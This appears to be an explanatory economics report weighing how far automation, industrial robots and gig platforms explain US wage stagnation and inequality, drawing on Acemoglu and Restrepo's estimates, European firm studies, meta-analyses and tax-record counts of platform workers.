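Evidence on quitting helps separate rents from compensation for bad conditions. Someone who earns extra only because the work is dangerous has no special reason to stay, while someone earning a rent does. Automation moved people from jobs that workers seldom quit to jobs they quit more often. However, the estimates differ by more than a factor of two, and the central value of 35 per cent has a standard error of 12 percentage points.

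### How much automation explains

In the 2025 paper, automation explains 52 per cent of the rise in *between-group inequality* since 1980, meaning wage differences between the 500 groups. Adding the channels one at a time gives:

| Channels included | Share of between-group wage changes explained |
|---|---|
| Changes in the mix of industries | 7% |
| Plus displacement | 63% |
| Plus ripple effects | 42% |
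| Plus lost rents | 52% |

Ripple effects lower the figure because a displaced group bears only about 40 per cent of the shock to its wages, and other groups bear the rest. Lost rents do not spread in this way, since a painter who leaves a $30 job for a $20 job does not pass the $10 loss on to anyone. That is why rents account for 10 of the 52 points.

The 52 per cent figure is fairly stable. Across the alternative settings that Acemoglu and Restrepo tried, it ranged from 44 to 53 per cent. The effects on the level of wages are much more sensitive to how large the lost rents were:

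| Effect of automation, 1980–2016 | Extra pay in automated jobs: 20% | 35% (main estimate) | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average real wage | +1.9% | +0.5% | −0.7% |
| Real wage of men without a college degree | −6.8% | −8.0% | −9.0% |
| Real wage of women without a college degree | −0.8% | −2.2% | −3.3% |
| Productivity gain before lost rents | +3.0% | +3.0% | +3.0% |
| Productivity gain after lost rents | +1.3% | +0.3% | −0.5% |

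Without any lost rents, automation would have raised the average wage by about 4.5 per cent. Acemoglu and Restrepo report that rent dissipation offset 60 per cent of the productivity gain if lost rents were 20 per cent, and 90 per cent of it if they were 35 per cent. If they were 50 per cent, which the evidence does not rule out, automation would have made the economy less productive.

The evidence that automation widened wage gaps between groups is considerably stronger than the evidence about its effect on the average wage. The wider gaps appear directly in the data on 500 groups, while the effect on the average is a model result that could be positive or negative, depending on how large the lost rents were.

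The estimates also leave a good deal of stagnation unexplained. The real wages of men without a college degree fell by 6.5 per cent between 1980 and 2016, and in the model automation lowered them by 8 per cent. Without that effect, their wages would have risen by about 1.5 per cent in 36 years, which still counts as stagnation. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute nearly all the productivity growth of those years to other technologies, such as better tools and new products. Those technologies should have raised these men's pay too, but something evidently prevented it. For women without a degree, whose real wages rose by 10.6 per cent, the same calculation gives a rise of about 13 per cent.

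The 52 per cent attributed to automation is a share of the rise in wage inequality between groups, not of the gap between productivity and median pay. Wage differences also grew among people of the same age, sex and education, and the rise in chief executives' pay is one example. According to Acemoglu and Restrepo, automation narrowed differences within the groups it affected. If half the growth in overall wage inequality had been between groups, automation would account for about a quarter of the total, and less after allowing for the narrowing within groups.

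### Is the labour share a good sign of automation?

The calculation starts from falling labour shares, but a labour share can fall because firms raise prices faster than wages, as with the record low of 2026, or because a union collapses and pay drops. If researchers counted every such fall as automation, they would blame automation for lower wages even when the lower wages had caused the fall in labour share.

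Acemoglu and Restrepo try to avoid this by using only the part of the fall that can be predicted from the use of machines. Across 49 industries, they compared the change in the labour share since 1987 with the spread of industrial robots and spending on specialised software and dedicated machinery. These measures explain about half of the differences between industries in how much the labour share changed. In the 2022 study they also adjusted for firms' pricing power and for changes in the cost of labour and capital, and concluded that their measure captured automation and, to a lesser degree, offshoring. They found no major role for rising market power or the decline of unions.

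This is a reasonable approach, but it cannot fully separate causes that affected the same industries at the same time. Car and metal plants installed many robots, and they were also heavily unionised and exposed to imports. If unions lost ground in the plants where robots arrived, a regression will attribute some of the effect of weaker unions on wages to robots. In the 2025 paper, Acemoglu and Restrepo control for the share of each group that worked in manufacturing in 1980, which helps with causes that affected manufacturing as a whole but less with differences between kinds of factory.

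The industry data also begin in 1987, and Acemoglu and Restrepo extend the later trend back over the missing years. Men's wages fell sharply in the early and mid-1980s, so the data leave out some of the most important years.

### Are routine jobs the ones that machines took?

Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that firms automated only routine tasks between 1980 and 2016. They define routine jobs as the third of occupations with the most routine content in a government database. They also assume that within an industry, automation displaced every group of workers from routine work at the same rate. A welder and a payroll clerk at the same car maker would then lose tasks equally fast, even if the company bought robots for welding and left payroll alone. They report that their results held up under other definitions of routine work.

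In Autor and Thompson's study, accounting clerks lost routine tasks and their pay rose because the remaining work needed more training. The formula, however, counts every lost routine task against a group. Both findings can be true, since the pay of the remaining clerks could rise while the women who used to do that work, as a group, ended up in worse jobs. But the formula does not distinguish between software that makes a worker's remaining tasks more valuable and software that leaves only unskilled tasks, so two groups could have the same task displacement and quite different changes in pay.

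### Do rents stay fixed?

In the 2025 model, each job's rent is a fixed percentage on top of the basic wage, so workers cannot save their jobs by accepting less when a machine becomes available. Some real arrangements work like this, such as national union contracts and licensing rules, but some workers can bargain. In the earlier example, the factory worker could offer to stay for $26 an hour. The firm would do better than with the $27 machine, the worker would still earn $6 more than elsewhere, and the economy would avoid the waste. Acemoglu and Restrepo acknowledge that such bargaining would remove the inefficiency.

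They test the assumption by comparing two estimates. If rents are fixed, workers can lose them only by leaving the jobs that pay them, so measuring people's moves between jobs should give about the same loss as measuring wages directly. The direct measure gave 37 per cent, and the measures based on moves gave 20 to 45 per cent. These results broadly agree, but the range is wide enough that rents could also have shrunk somewhat within jobs without this showing up in the comparison.

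If a union lost the power to hold up pay at a plant that stayed open, the upper part of the group's pay scale would fall, just as it does when machines take the good jobs. The measures based on moves between jobs would not capture that fall, because nobody changed jobs. Those measures still show a loss, so weaker bargaining within existing jobs cannot explain the whole pattern.

### The missing productivity

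The Economic Policy Institute rejects automation as an explanation for wage stagnation. In *Identifying the policy levers generating wage suppression and wage inequality*, Mishel and Bivens (2021) argue that the measures used in the leading studies of automation fail to explain wage trends, particularly since 1995. In an appendix to that report, *The failure of automation and skill gaps to explain wage suppression*, they also dispute the older idea that pay stagnated because workers lacked the skills for computerised workplaces. In the institute's *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* (2024), Josh Bivens and Ben Zipperer argue that technology has little to do with slow wage growth and blame policy decisions that weakened workers' bargaining position.

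The Institute's case rests partly on productivity growth, which slowed sharply after 1973 and stayed slow until the mid-1990s. If machines had been replacing people unusually fast since the 1970s, output per hour should have grown unusually fast.

The timing also looks wrong for automation to explain wage stagnation. Output per hour grew quickly between 1996 and 2002, and those were among the best years for ordinary workers' pay since 1973. If automation was behind that growth, their pay should have suffered.

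Machines can displace many workers while saving very little money, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call "so-so automation". Self-checkout tills are a good example. They replace the cashier, but the customer does the scanning, and the shop saves only the difference between the cashier's wage and the cost of buying and supervising the machines. A technology that was much cheaper than the cashier would also displace the cashier, but it would lower prices noticeably and create more work elsewhere. So-so automation has almost no productivity effect to make up for the lost jobs, so it can leave workers worse off than a much better machine would.

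Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that the tasks firms automated between 1980 and 2016 made up about 10 per cent of production costs, and that machines did them about 30 per cent more cheaply. Multiplying the two gives the 3 per cent productivity gain, which is less than 0.1 per cent a year. A gain that small could easily go unnoticed in the national statistics, especially if other kinds of innovation slowed down at the same time.

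How much automation adds to productivity also depends on the measure. In the 2025 model, automation raised total output by 14.4 per cent with the same number of workers, which is a sizeable rise in output per hour. But nearly all the extra output went into making the machines, and consumption rose by only about 0.5 per cent. The Institute's productivity index subtracts the wear and tear on buildings and equipment, so its rise should be closer to the smaller figure. A slow rise in that index is therefore weak evidence against heavy so-so automation.

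The reply lacks independent evidence that American automation really was so-so. Acemoglu and Restrepo took the 30 per cent saving from their research on industrial robots and applied it to every industry and technology, because they had no detailed data on the others. The small productivity gain follows largely from that assumption. If software had saved firms 60 per cent, the productivity gain before lost rents would roughly double. Every group's wage would be higher than in the published estimates, and automation would look much less like a cause of stagnation, though it would still have widened the gaps between groups.

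The reply is also weaker on the objection about timing. The main estimates compare only 1980 with 2016, so they cannot show why ordinary pay fell until the mid-1990s, rose for six years and then stalled. When Acemoglu and Restrepo split the period, they found signs that automation destroyed more rents in the early years than in the later ones. This would make sense if firms automated the most overpaid jobs first, and it would fit the long fall in pay before 1996, but Acemoglu and Restrepo describe the evidence as only suggestive. The Institute's explanation also fits the late 1990s poorly, because pay rose while union membership kept shrinking as a share of the workforce.

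## What happens to pay in places and firms that automate?

The estimate that machines save firms about 30 per cent came from research on industrial robots, the kind of automation economists have studied most closely. The International Federation of Robotics defines an industrial robot as a machine that runs without an operator and that firms can reprogram for several manual jobs, such as welding, painting or packing. Lifts and conveyor belts do not qualify. The federation surveys robot suppliers every year, so researchers know roughly how many robots each industry has in each country and can study how pay changed where firms installed them.

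### American areas with more robots

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, compared 722 commuting zones, which are groups of American counties that make up local labour markets. Nobody had counted the robots in each zone, so they predicted the number from the local mix of industries. For every industry they worked out the following product, and then added up the results:

(industry's share of the zone's jobs in 1970) × (robots per thousand workers that the industry added in five European countries, 1993–2007)

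Suppose carmakers provided 10 per cent of a zone's jobs in 1970, European carmakers added 20 robots per thousand workers, and no other local industry added any. The zone's exposure is 0.10 × 20, or 2 robots per thousand workers.

Acemoglu and Restrepo used European robot purchases to study American wages because American purchases could give misleading results. A carmaker might buy robots because its union had won a large raise, or put off buying them because of a local recession, and either event would affect jobs and pay directly. Firms in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden had no reason to respond to a slump in Detroit. These countries were ahead of the United States in robotics, so their purchases indicate which industries robots were becoming useful in. The main measure excludes Germany, which was so far ahead that its pattern might not apply to America.

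"Robots and Jobs: Evidence from US Labor Markets" found that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of a commuting zone's population in work by 0.39 percentage points and its average hourly wage by 0.77 per cent, relative to a zone with no exposure. The United States added about that many robots between 1993 and 2007. Each robot reduced employment in the zone by about six jobs. Most of the losses were in manufacturing and blue-collar work, but construction, shops and personal services also shrank, probably because people who had lost work or pay spent less locally.

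The main worry about this method is that zones with many robots might have been declining for other reasons. But between 1970 and 1990, before robots spread, employment and wages in these zones followed similar trends to those in other zones. The car industry accounts for two-thirds of the differences in exposure between zones and had many other problems, which could explain the results. But robots in other industries had a similar effect on wages, though Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated it much less precisely. Spending on computers and other equipment was not associated with lower employment or wages. Something that hit the same industries in every rich country could still distort the results. Chinese imports are the obvious candidate, but the effect remained when Acemoglu and Restrepo controlled for them.

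Extending the data to 2014 raised the estimated wage loss per robot to about 1.1 per cent and reduced the estimated employment loss to about 0.25 points. That would make sense if some people who lost work later found it again at lower pay.

All these figures come from comparing zones, as in the example of Ashby and Milton. To estimate the national effect, Acemoglu and Restrepo added a model in which robots make goods cheaper across the country and raise profits that people everywhere share. This reduces the estimated losses to 0.2 points of employment and 0.42 per cent of wages, or 3.3 jobs per robot. On a wage of $24 an hour, 0.42 per cent is ten cents, while Dube's estimate of the shortfall in the median wage was about $9. America also had only about 0.4 robots per thousand workers in the early 1990s, when the long fall in ordinary pay was almost over. Industrial robots can therefore explain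 damage in particular places, but very little of the general stagnation.

### The German result

Germany has far more robots per worker than the United States, so one might expect its workers to have fared worse. Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021), in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, applied almost the same method to 402 German areas from 1994 to 2014. The average area added about 4.6 robots per thousand workers, and the effects looked like this:

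| Effect in German areas | All sectors | Manufacturing | Other sectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs per extra robot | +0.3 | −1.7 | +2.0 |
| Average wage, per extra robot per thousand workers | −0.04% | −0.11% | +0.09% |

Manufacturing lost jobs and other sectors gained about as many. *German Robots*, an earlier version of the study, estimates the loss at roughly 275,000 manufacturing jobs, or almost 23 per cent of the sector's decline over those twenty years. The figures in the table are imprecise, and none is statistically significant under the study's more cautious calculation of the margin of error. The evidence that robots did not reduce total employment is therefore firmer than the evidence on exactly how jobs moved between sectors.

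Nearly all the new jobs were in business services such as IT, cleaning and security, whereas in America services near the robots shrank. The German firms evidently grew enough to buy more from nearby businesses. Robots in the car industry drove the gains, and Dauth and colleagues suggest that Germany's large car exports helped, because a firm that sells worldwide can expand more when its costs fall.

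Some of those new service jobs may have been existing jobs that manufacturers moved to contractors. German firms were contracting out cleaning and security during the same years, usually at lower pay, and firms that bought robots may have contracted out more than others. Dauth and colleagues raise this possibility but do not test it.

Social security records also made it possible to follow individual people. Manufacturing workers in areas with many robots became more likely to stay at their original plant, where many moved into better-paid work with fewer routine tasks. The plants cut jobs mainly by hiring fewer young people, who started their careers in services instead. Young people in these areas also became more likely to go to university and less likely to take up vocational training.

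Robots hardly changed the earnings of the average manufacturing worker. Those who stayed at their plants earned more, while those who had to leave lost a lot of income and did not easily recover it, so two people with the same training and job in 1994 could later have very different pay.

Unions may explain part of the difference from America. German manufacturing job losses were concentrated in areas with weaker unions. Dismissing workers is also expensive in Germany, which gives a firm a reason to find new tasks for a welder whose work a robot has taken over.

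### Firms that buy robots

Studies of individual firms tend to make robots look good for workers. *Robots and Workers* (Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen, 2025) used Dutch import records from 2009 to 2020 to identify firms that had bought robots. These firms produced about 15 per cent more than similar firms and employed 4 per cent more people, but their labour share was about 5 percentage points lower.

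Adding up such results does not show how robots affect a whole country. Firms that buy robots are usually more productive, and many were already growing faster. They also take customers from their rivals. In the Dutch data, employment fell at firms whose competitors adopted robots.

Acemoglu and colleagues then separated workers whose tasks robots could do, mainly blue-collar workers with routine jobs, from everyone else in these firms. They estimated the effect on wages in two ways:

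| Change in real wages after a firm adopts robots | Workers whose tasks robots could do | Other workers |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing workers at firms with and without robots | −5.4% | +3.4% |
| Comparing the same people over time | −1% | +1.5% |

The second row is a more reliable measure of how robots changed a given person's pay. Firms that went on to buy robots already employed people with greater earning power, especially in the jobs that robots could not do, so some of the wage differences in the first row existed before the robots arrived. The direction of the effects is the same in both rows. Robots raised pay for some people in a firm and lowered it for others, and both changes were modest.

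### A sudden jump in automation spending

Most automation involves no robots. In *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?*, Bessen, Goos and colleagues (2025) studied firms in every part of the Dutch private sector except finance. They measured automation by firms' recorded spending on automation services from outside specialists, which includes technology such as self-service checkouts, warehouse systems and automated customer service. The 2020 version of the paper covers 35,567 firms from 2000 to 2016, with about 5 million workers a year. The average firm's spending on these services equalled only 0.44 per cent of its other costs, or about €1,000 per worker.

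Firms spend unevenly on automation and may spend little for years before installing a new system. Bessen and colleagues counted a year as a spike if automation spending, as a share of costs, was at least three times the firm's average in its other years. A firm that normally spent 1 per cent of its costs on automation would have to spend at least 3 per cent for a year to count. About 29 per cent of firms had at least one spike, and most of those had only one.

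The study uses a difference-in-differences design, following people who had worked at a firm for at least three years before its spike and comparing them with similar people at firms whose spike came later. Both groups work for firms that automate at some point, so the comparison avoids the problem that automating firms differ from firms that never automate.

Over the five years after the spike, the workers lost income worth 9 per cent of one year's earnings, or €3,600 in total for someone on €40,000 a year. They became more likely to leave the firm. The loss came from working fewer days, and there was no sign that their daily wage fell. Losses were larger in small firms and among older and middle-educated workers. In the 2020 version, which put the average loss at 10 per cent, workers who were low-paid for their age also lost more. Unemployment and other benefits offset only part of the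 loss, and older workers became more likely to retire early.

An average loss of 9 per cent probably combines many people who lost nothing with a few who were out of work for months. Those months would not show up in figures for hourly or median pay, so automation can cost workers a lot of income without adding to measured wage stagnation.

Bessen and colleagues found no such effect from spending on computers. This fits the American finding that robots reduced employment while computers and other equipment did not, and is a reason not to treat every new technology as automation.

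The two Dutch studies are more consistent than they seem. Bessen and colleagues reported zero effect on daily wages, but they averaged across all long-serving workers at a firm. The robot study found small losses for some workers and small gains for others, which would average out to nearly zero.

### The average of the robot studies

By the early 2020s, dozens of papers had studied robots and wages, with conflicting results. Three teams combined them in meta-analyses, which convert estimates from many studies into a common unit, calculate an average and look for reasons the results differ.

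Guarascio, Piccirillo and Reljic (2025), in *Robots vs. Workers*, collected studies of employment, some of which also covered wages. Jurkat, Klump and Schneider (2025), in *Robots and wages*, concentrated on pay, as did a team at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand: Logchies, Coupé and Reed (2024), in *Do Robots Decrease Humans' Wages?*

Each team also checked for publication bias, which arises when researchers or journals prefer certain results. Small studies give imprecise estimates, but without this bias the estimates should scatter evenly around the true value. If they lean heavily towards wage losses, some small studies that found gains have probably gone unpublished.

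| Meta-analysis | Wage studies | Wage estimates | Average effect on wages | Publication bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarascio and colleagues | 19 | 195 | Close to zero | Towards wage losses |
| Jurkat and colleagues | 55 | 2,468 | Close to zero, not significant | Little in general, but towards losses in papers on the US |
| Logchies and colleagues | 52 | 2,586 | No clear sign of a sizeable effect | Inconsistent results |

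The teams drew on much the same literature, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three separate confirmations would be. It still counts against the idea that robots have pushed down wages everywhere. In an article for RNZ (2025), New Zealand's public broadcaster, the Canterbury team wrote that the average effect was too small to reach even the minimum threshold for economic significance, but that robots might affect wages in specific industries and countries or among certain groups.

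Guarascio and colleagues found adverse effects in the United States, in manufacturing and in middle-skilled occupations, where the theory of routine work predicts them. Jurkat and colleagues, however, found no economically significant wage effect for any group of countries or workers.

### What "close to zero" measures

The common unit in the first of these meta-analyses is a *partial correlation*, a number between −1 and 1. In their working paper, *Will robot replace workers?* (2024), Guarascio and colleagues give the formula:

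partial correlation = t ÷ √(t² + degrees of freedom)

Here t is the estimate divided by its standard error, which measures how clearly the effect differs from zero, and the degrees of freedom are roughly the number of observations. The formula does not include the percentage change in wages. For any given t, a large number of observations also pushes the result towards zero.

The American study, which reports one of the best-known findings of wage losses from robots, illustrates this. Its wage estimate of −0.77 per cent is statistically very clear, with a t of about −5. But the regression used 87,100 observations, one for each demographic group in each zone, so the partial correlation is only about −0.02, which is practically zero. The employment estimate has a slightly weaker t of about −4, but it comes from only 722 observations, so its partial correlation is larger, at about −0.16.

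Guarascio and colleagues calculated an average of −0.03 for wages before correcting for publication bias, and between −0.004 and −0.006 when they gave weight only to the most precise estimates. Other corrections made the average slightly positive. A value of −0.03 means that robots account for little of the variation in wages in the typical dataset, but wage losses could still be as large as those Acemoglu and Restrepo found, or larger.

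### Small averages and large American gaps

Much of the apparent conflict between the near-zero average and the claim that automation explains 52 per cent of the rise in American wage inequality between groups arises because the two figures cover different things.

The American estimate covers every kind of automation since 1980, including specialised software and automated machinery that does a single job. The meta-analyses cover robots, so they miss workers such as a clerk whose work went to payroll software. Guarascio and colleagues deliberately left out studies that did not separate robots from other technologies. Robots were a small part of total automation. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that the robots America added between 1993 and 2007 reduced national employment by about 3 jobs per thousand workers, while in their model firms automated tasks worth about 10 per cent of production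 costs between 1980 and 2016. These figures measure different things, but the difference in scale is large enough to matter.

Averages also hide opposite changes. The less cautious Dutch figures show a loss of 5.4 per cent for workers whose tasks robots could do and a gain of 3.4 per cent for the rest. If 40 per cent of workers were in the losing group, the average wage would fall by only 0.1 per cent, while a gap of almost 9 per cent would open up between the two groups. That gap would appear in a study of inequality but not in a study of average wages. This averaging is probably the most important part of the explanation, although it fits awkwardly with the finding of Jurkat and colleagues that no subgroup of workers had a sizeable wage effect. However, subgroups in these studies are often as broad as "low-skilled", which mixes machine operators with cleaners whom no robot threatened.

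Comparisons between places can miss changes in pay between groups for another reason. In Germany, school-leavers who would once have joined a car plant took service jobs in the same town. If they compete for work with others across the country, they also hold down pay for people without degrees in towns that have no robots. The pay gap between towns then stays small even as the gap between graduates and non-graduates grows. A comparison of demographic groups across the whole country would detect this change.

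Differences between countries explain less than they first appear to. The working paper's regressions show lower wage effects in American studies than in studies of other rich countries, but the effects in studies of the European Union were lower by almost the same amount. The American results stood out much more clearly for employment. If journals or researchers favoured negative results about the United States, as Jurkat and colleagues found, part of the apparent American exception may come from which papers were published. This casts some doubt on the size of the American robot estimates, though the study of 500 demographic groups does not rely on them alone.

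Most of these studies measure relative effects, so they cannot show whether robots also raised wages everywhere by making goods cheaper. Guarascio and colleagues found that studies of whole countries reported more favourable wage effects than studies of firms or industries, as one would expect if robots did raise wages everywhere. But countries differ in so many other ways that it is hard to attribute the difference to robots.

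The size of any shared gain depends on how much robots raised productivity. An early and influential study of 17 countries by Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels found that robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to the growth of output per hour between 1993 and 2007. Later researchers repeated the analysis using only manufacturing and mining, where most robots are, and found an effect half as large. Schneider (2025), in *Do robots boost productivity?*, combined 1,849 estimates from 85 studies and concluded that robots had given productivity a small boost at best. Publication bias in these studies favoured large gains. Schneider works for VDMA, a German engineering industry association that would probably have preferred to see a larger effect.

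This evidence provides some of the independent support that the argument about so-so automation lacked. It suggests that the losses in places like the American car towns were not offset by a large rise in wages elsewhere. But it covers only robots, and the assumption that software saved firms as little as robots did is still untested.

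## How many people work through gig platforms?

Gig apps could have held down ordinary pay only if many people work through them or compete with people who do. Published counts for the United States range from about 1 per cent of workers to more than a third. At the top end, *38% of American Workers Earn Money From Gig Work* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports 64 million people, but that figure covers freelance work in general, and by every narrower count only a small part of it goes through apps.

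### Whom to count

Researchers have no agreed definition of platform work. According to the introduction to *The Changing Nature of Work* (2026), a volume of studies on measuring new kinds of employment, the economist Anne Polivka identifies several choices researchers must make: whether to include online tasks as well as work in person, whether to count renting out property, how much control the platform must have over prices and customers, and how much and how recently a person must have worked.

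Estimates vary widely depending on what counts as gig work and over what period. In 2016 the Pew Research Center found that 24 per cent of American adults had earned money from gig work in the past year, but it included people who filled in online surveys or sold things through classified ads. Pew later used a narrower definition and found that 16 per cent had ever earned money on a gig platform and 4 per cent were doing so at the time, according to the Gig Economy Data Hub's *American Trends Panel*.

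Estimates of how many people work through gig platforms depend on whether a survey asks about main jobs or all paid work, and over what period. If a nurse drives for a ride-hailing app on a few weekends in March, a July survey that asks about her main job will record her as a hospital employee. She wouldn't report the driving if asked about all her paid work in the past week either, but she would if asked about the past year. *Understanding the Digital Platform Workforce in the US* (Atkins, Brummet and Johnson, 2026) estimates that 1.6 per cent of adults had done platform work as their main job in the past week, but 4.4 per cent had done some in the past six months.

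### The official surveys

The Bureau of Labor Statistics occasionally adds questions about unusual work arrangements to its monthly household survey. In May 2017 it asked for the first time about short jobs that people find, and get paid for, through a website or app. The Bureau's *Electronically mediated work* explains that many people said yes by mistake, so staff corrected the data by hand using respondents' descriptions of their work. The corrected count was 1.6 million platform workers, about 1 per cent of the employed, including people who did it as a second job, according to MIT Technology Review's *Over a million Americans rely for income on gig work* (2018).

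The Bureau of Labor Statistics rewrote its questions about platform work for July 2023 but did not publish the answers with the other results. Its *Contingent and Alternative Employment Arrangements* (2024) therefore counts independent contractors of all kinds, from estate agents to builders. They made up 7.4 per cent of employed people by main job, up from 6.9 per cent in 2017 but the same share as in 2005, before ride-hailing apps existed. Another 1.9 million people were independent contractors in their second job.

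The Bureau ran the supplement again in 2025 and planned another for 2026 with a longer window. *Report on Cognitive Testing for the 2026 Contingent Worker Supplement* (Kaplan, Walker and Narine, 2026) describes the Bureau's tests of questions about the last four weeks as well as the last week. In the online test, 243 people had done app work within four weeks, and 30 of them had done none in the latest week. The participants came from a paid survey panel, so the proportion is not a reliable national estimate, but a one-week window clearly misses some app workers.

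### The Katz and Krueger episode

The Bureau ran no such survey between 2005 and 2017, when the apps appeared. In late 2015, the labour economists Lawrence Katz of Harvard and Alan Krueger of Princeton tried to fill the gap by putting similar questions to an online panel run by the RAND Corporation, a research institute. They reported the results in *The Rise and Nature of Alternative Work Arrangements in the United States, 1995–2015*.

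"Alternative" here meant independent contractors, on-call workers, agency temps and people whose employer contracts them out to another firm. Katz and Krueger found that such workers had risen from 10.7 per cent of the workforce in 2005 to 15.8 per cent. Their finding that these arrangements accounted for nearly all net growth in American employment over the decade became one of the most repeated facts about the gig economy. Yet only about 0.5 per cent of workers in their survey used an online platform, so even on these figures platforms accounted for no more than a tenth of the rise.

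The 2017 official survey then put the share at 10.1 per cent, slightly lower than in 2005. Katz and Krueger revised their view in *Understanding Trends in Alternative Work Arrangements in the United States* (2019), concluding that the share had probably risen by only 1 or 2 percentage points. The weak job market of 2015 had temporarily pushed some people into this sort of work, and their small online panel seems to have included too many people who did it. They also found that the standard official question on second jobs misses many of them, so they did not accept the Bureau's flat trend.

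Tax data support the revised view. In *Is Gig Work Changing the Labor Market?*, Garin, Jackson and Koustas (2022) found that the share of Americans whose main job was gig work had stayed roughly constant, excluding platform driving, which was usually a sideline.

### What the tax records show

The best counts of platform workers come from the forms that companies send to the Internal Revenue Service. Garin, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Platform Gig Work, 2012-2023*, picked out the forms that came from more than 90 platforms selling labour, leaving out sites for selling goods or renting property. The counts below add up the categories in their appendix:

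| Year | People with a tax form from a labour platform | Share who also had a job as an employee that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 21,000 | 56% |
| 2014 | 0.3m | 67% |
| 2016 | 2.0m | 76% |
| 2018 | 1.5m | 65% |
| 2019 | 1.8m | 66% |
| 2020 | 3.0m | 70% |
| 2021 | 5.0m | 72% |
| 2023 | 5.6m | 71% |

The fall in recorded platform work after 2016 is mostly due to a change in tax reporting. A firm that pays a contractor $600 or more in a year has to report it, and most delivery companies do so. Ride-hailing companies regard themselves as intermediaries that pass on the passenger's money, and use a different form that is required only above $20,000 and 200 transactions. Until 2016 the big platforms sent it to nearly all their drivers anyway. From 2017 some stopped, and nearly a million people a year dropped out of the federal records. In Massachusetts and Vermont, where state law required forms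 from $600, platform work kept growing.

The count for 2023 is therefore probably too low. It amounts to about 3 per cent of the roughly 190 million Americans whose work that year appears in the tax records. Axios' *Nearly 5% of Mass. workforce is doing app-based work, study finds* (2024) reports 7.3 million for 2022, compared with 5.2 million in that year's tax records. The higher figure comes from a study commissioned by Flex, the trade group of Uber, Lyft and DoorDash. Drivers below the thresholds could explain much of the difference, though the study also relied on a survey, and the industry has an interest in looking like a large source of work.

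### The pandemic

The number of platform workers tripled between 2019 and 2023. Most of the increase was in delivery, because households ordered in while far fewer people took rides. Chicago, which publishes its own count, had about 60 per cent fewer ride-hailing drivers in 2020 than in 2019, and in 2024 it still had about 20 per cent fewer than in 2019. More people also moved into platform work from industries where more people claimed unemployment benefits in 2020, which suggests that many turned to the apps because they had lost income.

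An earlier edition of the study, *The Evolution of Platform Gig Work, 2012-2021* (2023), ended at the height of the boom, when it was reasonable to expect the newcomers to leave as the economy recovered. Many did leave, but others replaced them and the total kept rising slowly. Some of the boom may be illusory, because drivers hidden by the $20,000 threshold would have first appeared in the records when they switched to delivery.

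The number of contractors outside the platforms who reported business income fell by 11.5 per cent between 2018 and 2023. After adjusting for missing forms, Garin and colleagues estimate that contract work of all kinds made up 11.2 per cent of the workforce in 2018 and 11.3 per cent in 2023. If firms had been turning employees into contractors on a large scale, that share should have risen more.

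### Small sums and second jobs

About 3.9 million of the 5.6 million platform workers in 2023 also had an ordinary job at some point that year. This is an upper limit on the number who did both at once, because some did one after the other, such as a cook who lost a restaurant job in spring and then delivered groceries until autumn.

Most earned little from self-employment. Of the 3 million who reported business income to the tax authorities, 2.4 million declared a profit under $15,000, roughly a year's full-time pay at the federal minimum wage. About 530,000, fewer than one in ten of all platform workers, declared more, though their profits may include income from other businesses. The remaining 2.6 million reported no business income. Many of them probably had little left after expenses, but others may not have declared what they earned.

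The companies' own figures on hours fit this. In 2023 DoorDash said that 90 per cent of its workers worked fewer than 10 hours a week, and Uber said that 48 per cent of its workers averaged fewer than 10 hours online and 71 per cent fewer than 20, according to the Oregon television station KTVZ. Both companies want regulators to see their workers as people earning a bit on the side, so these figures would deserve some suspicion if the tax records did not show a similar pattern.

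ADP Research's *The gig economy* (2025) used the payroll records of more than 1.1 million American employers. Independent contractors held 1.8 per cent of filled jobs in an average month of 2024, up from 1.4 per cent in 2019, and made up 2.5 per cent of everyone paid during the year. ADP says they received only 0.4 per cent of total pay. Its figures for average monthly earnings, $1,620 for a contractor and $2,620 for a full-time employee, imply a share nearer 1 per cent, but the share is very small either way. The data cover consultants and doctors as well as drivers, and only at firms that use ADP, so they indicate the scale of contracting rather than the number of platform workers.

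Worldwide estimates are much rougher. *Lessons from Online Gig Work in India and Indonesia* (Natarajan, Barua and colleagues) cites 435 million gig workers in 2023, or 12 per cent of the global job market. That is the top of a World Bank range that starts at 154 million. The figure also has little bearing on stagnant pay in rich countries. In India, where 88 per cent of jobs were informal in 2024, people who take up platform work often aren't leaving a stable job.

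### Did the apps come too late?

Amazon Mechanical Turk, which began in 2005 and pays people for short online tasks, is usually considered the first digital work platform. The long decline in American pay from 1973 to 1996 was over by then. Platform work remained negligible for years afterwards, with 21,000 workers in the tax records for 2012 and about 300,000 for 2014.

In the Economic Policy Institute's indexes, productivity outgrew the pay of nonsupervisory workers by about 39 per cent between early 1973 and early 2014. By the third quarter of 2026 the gap was about 51 per cent. More than three-quarters of it had therefore opened before platform work reached half a million people.

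The timing doesn't rule out gig platforms as a cause of slow pay growth since 2019, when platform work tripled and pay again grew more slowly than productivity. But low-paid workers' wages grew quickly for part of that period, which is evidence against this explanation because these workers are the most likely to face competition from drivers and couriers.

### An illustrative calculation

Even for recent years, the numbers are small. Suppose that 4 per cent of workers get half their income from platforms, and that this half pays 25 per cent less than they could have earned elsewhere. These are assumptions chosen to show the scale, not estimates. Average pay then falls by

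0.04 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.005, or 0.5 per cent

If 4 per cent of workers get half their income from platforms, at a quarter less pay, average pay falls by 0.5 per cent, or 12 cents on a wage of $24 an hour. The shortfall in the median wage is about $9, or 27 per cent. The assumption that platform workers get half their income from the apps is also generous, because many earn a few thousand dollars on top of a regular job. Doubling all three numbers, so that 8 per cent of workers get their entire income from platforms at half the pay, lowers average pay by 4 per cent, which is about a seventh of the shortfall.

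The calculation is for mean pay. Median pay would fall only if platform work moved people from the upper half of the pay scale to the lower half, and the official median excludes the self-employed anyway.

The calculation leaves out several effects. Platform workers usually get no health insurance, sick pay or unemployment insurance from the company, which would make their loss larger. Some would have had no work without the apps, so platforms raised their income and it is wrong to compare their pay with that of a better-paid job. The calculation also doesn't include the value of being able to choose one's hours.

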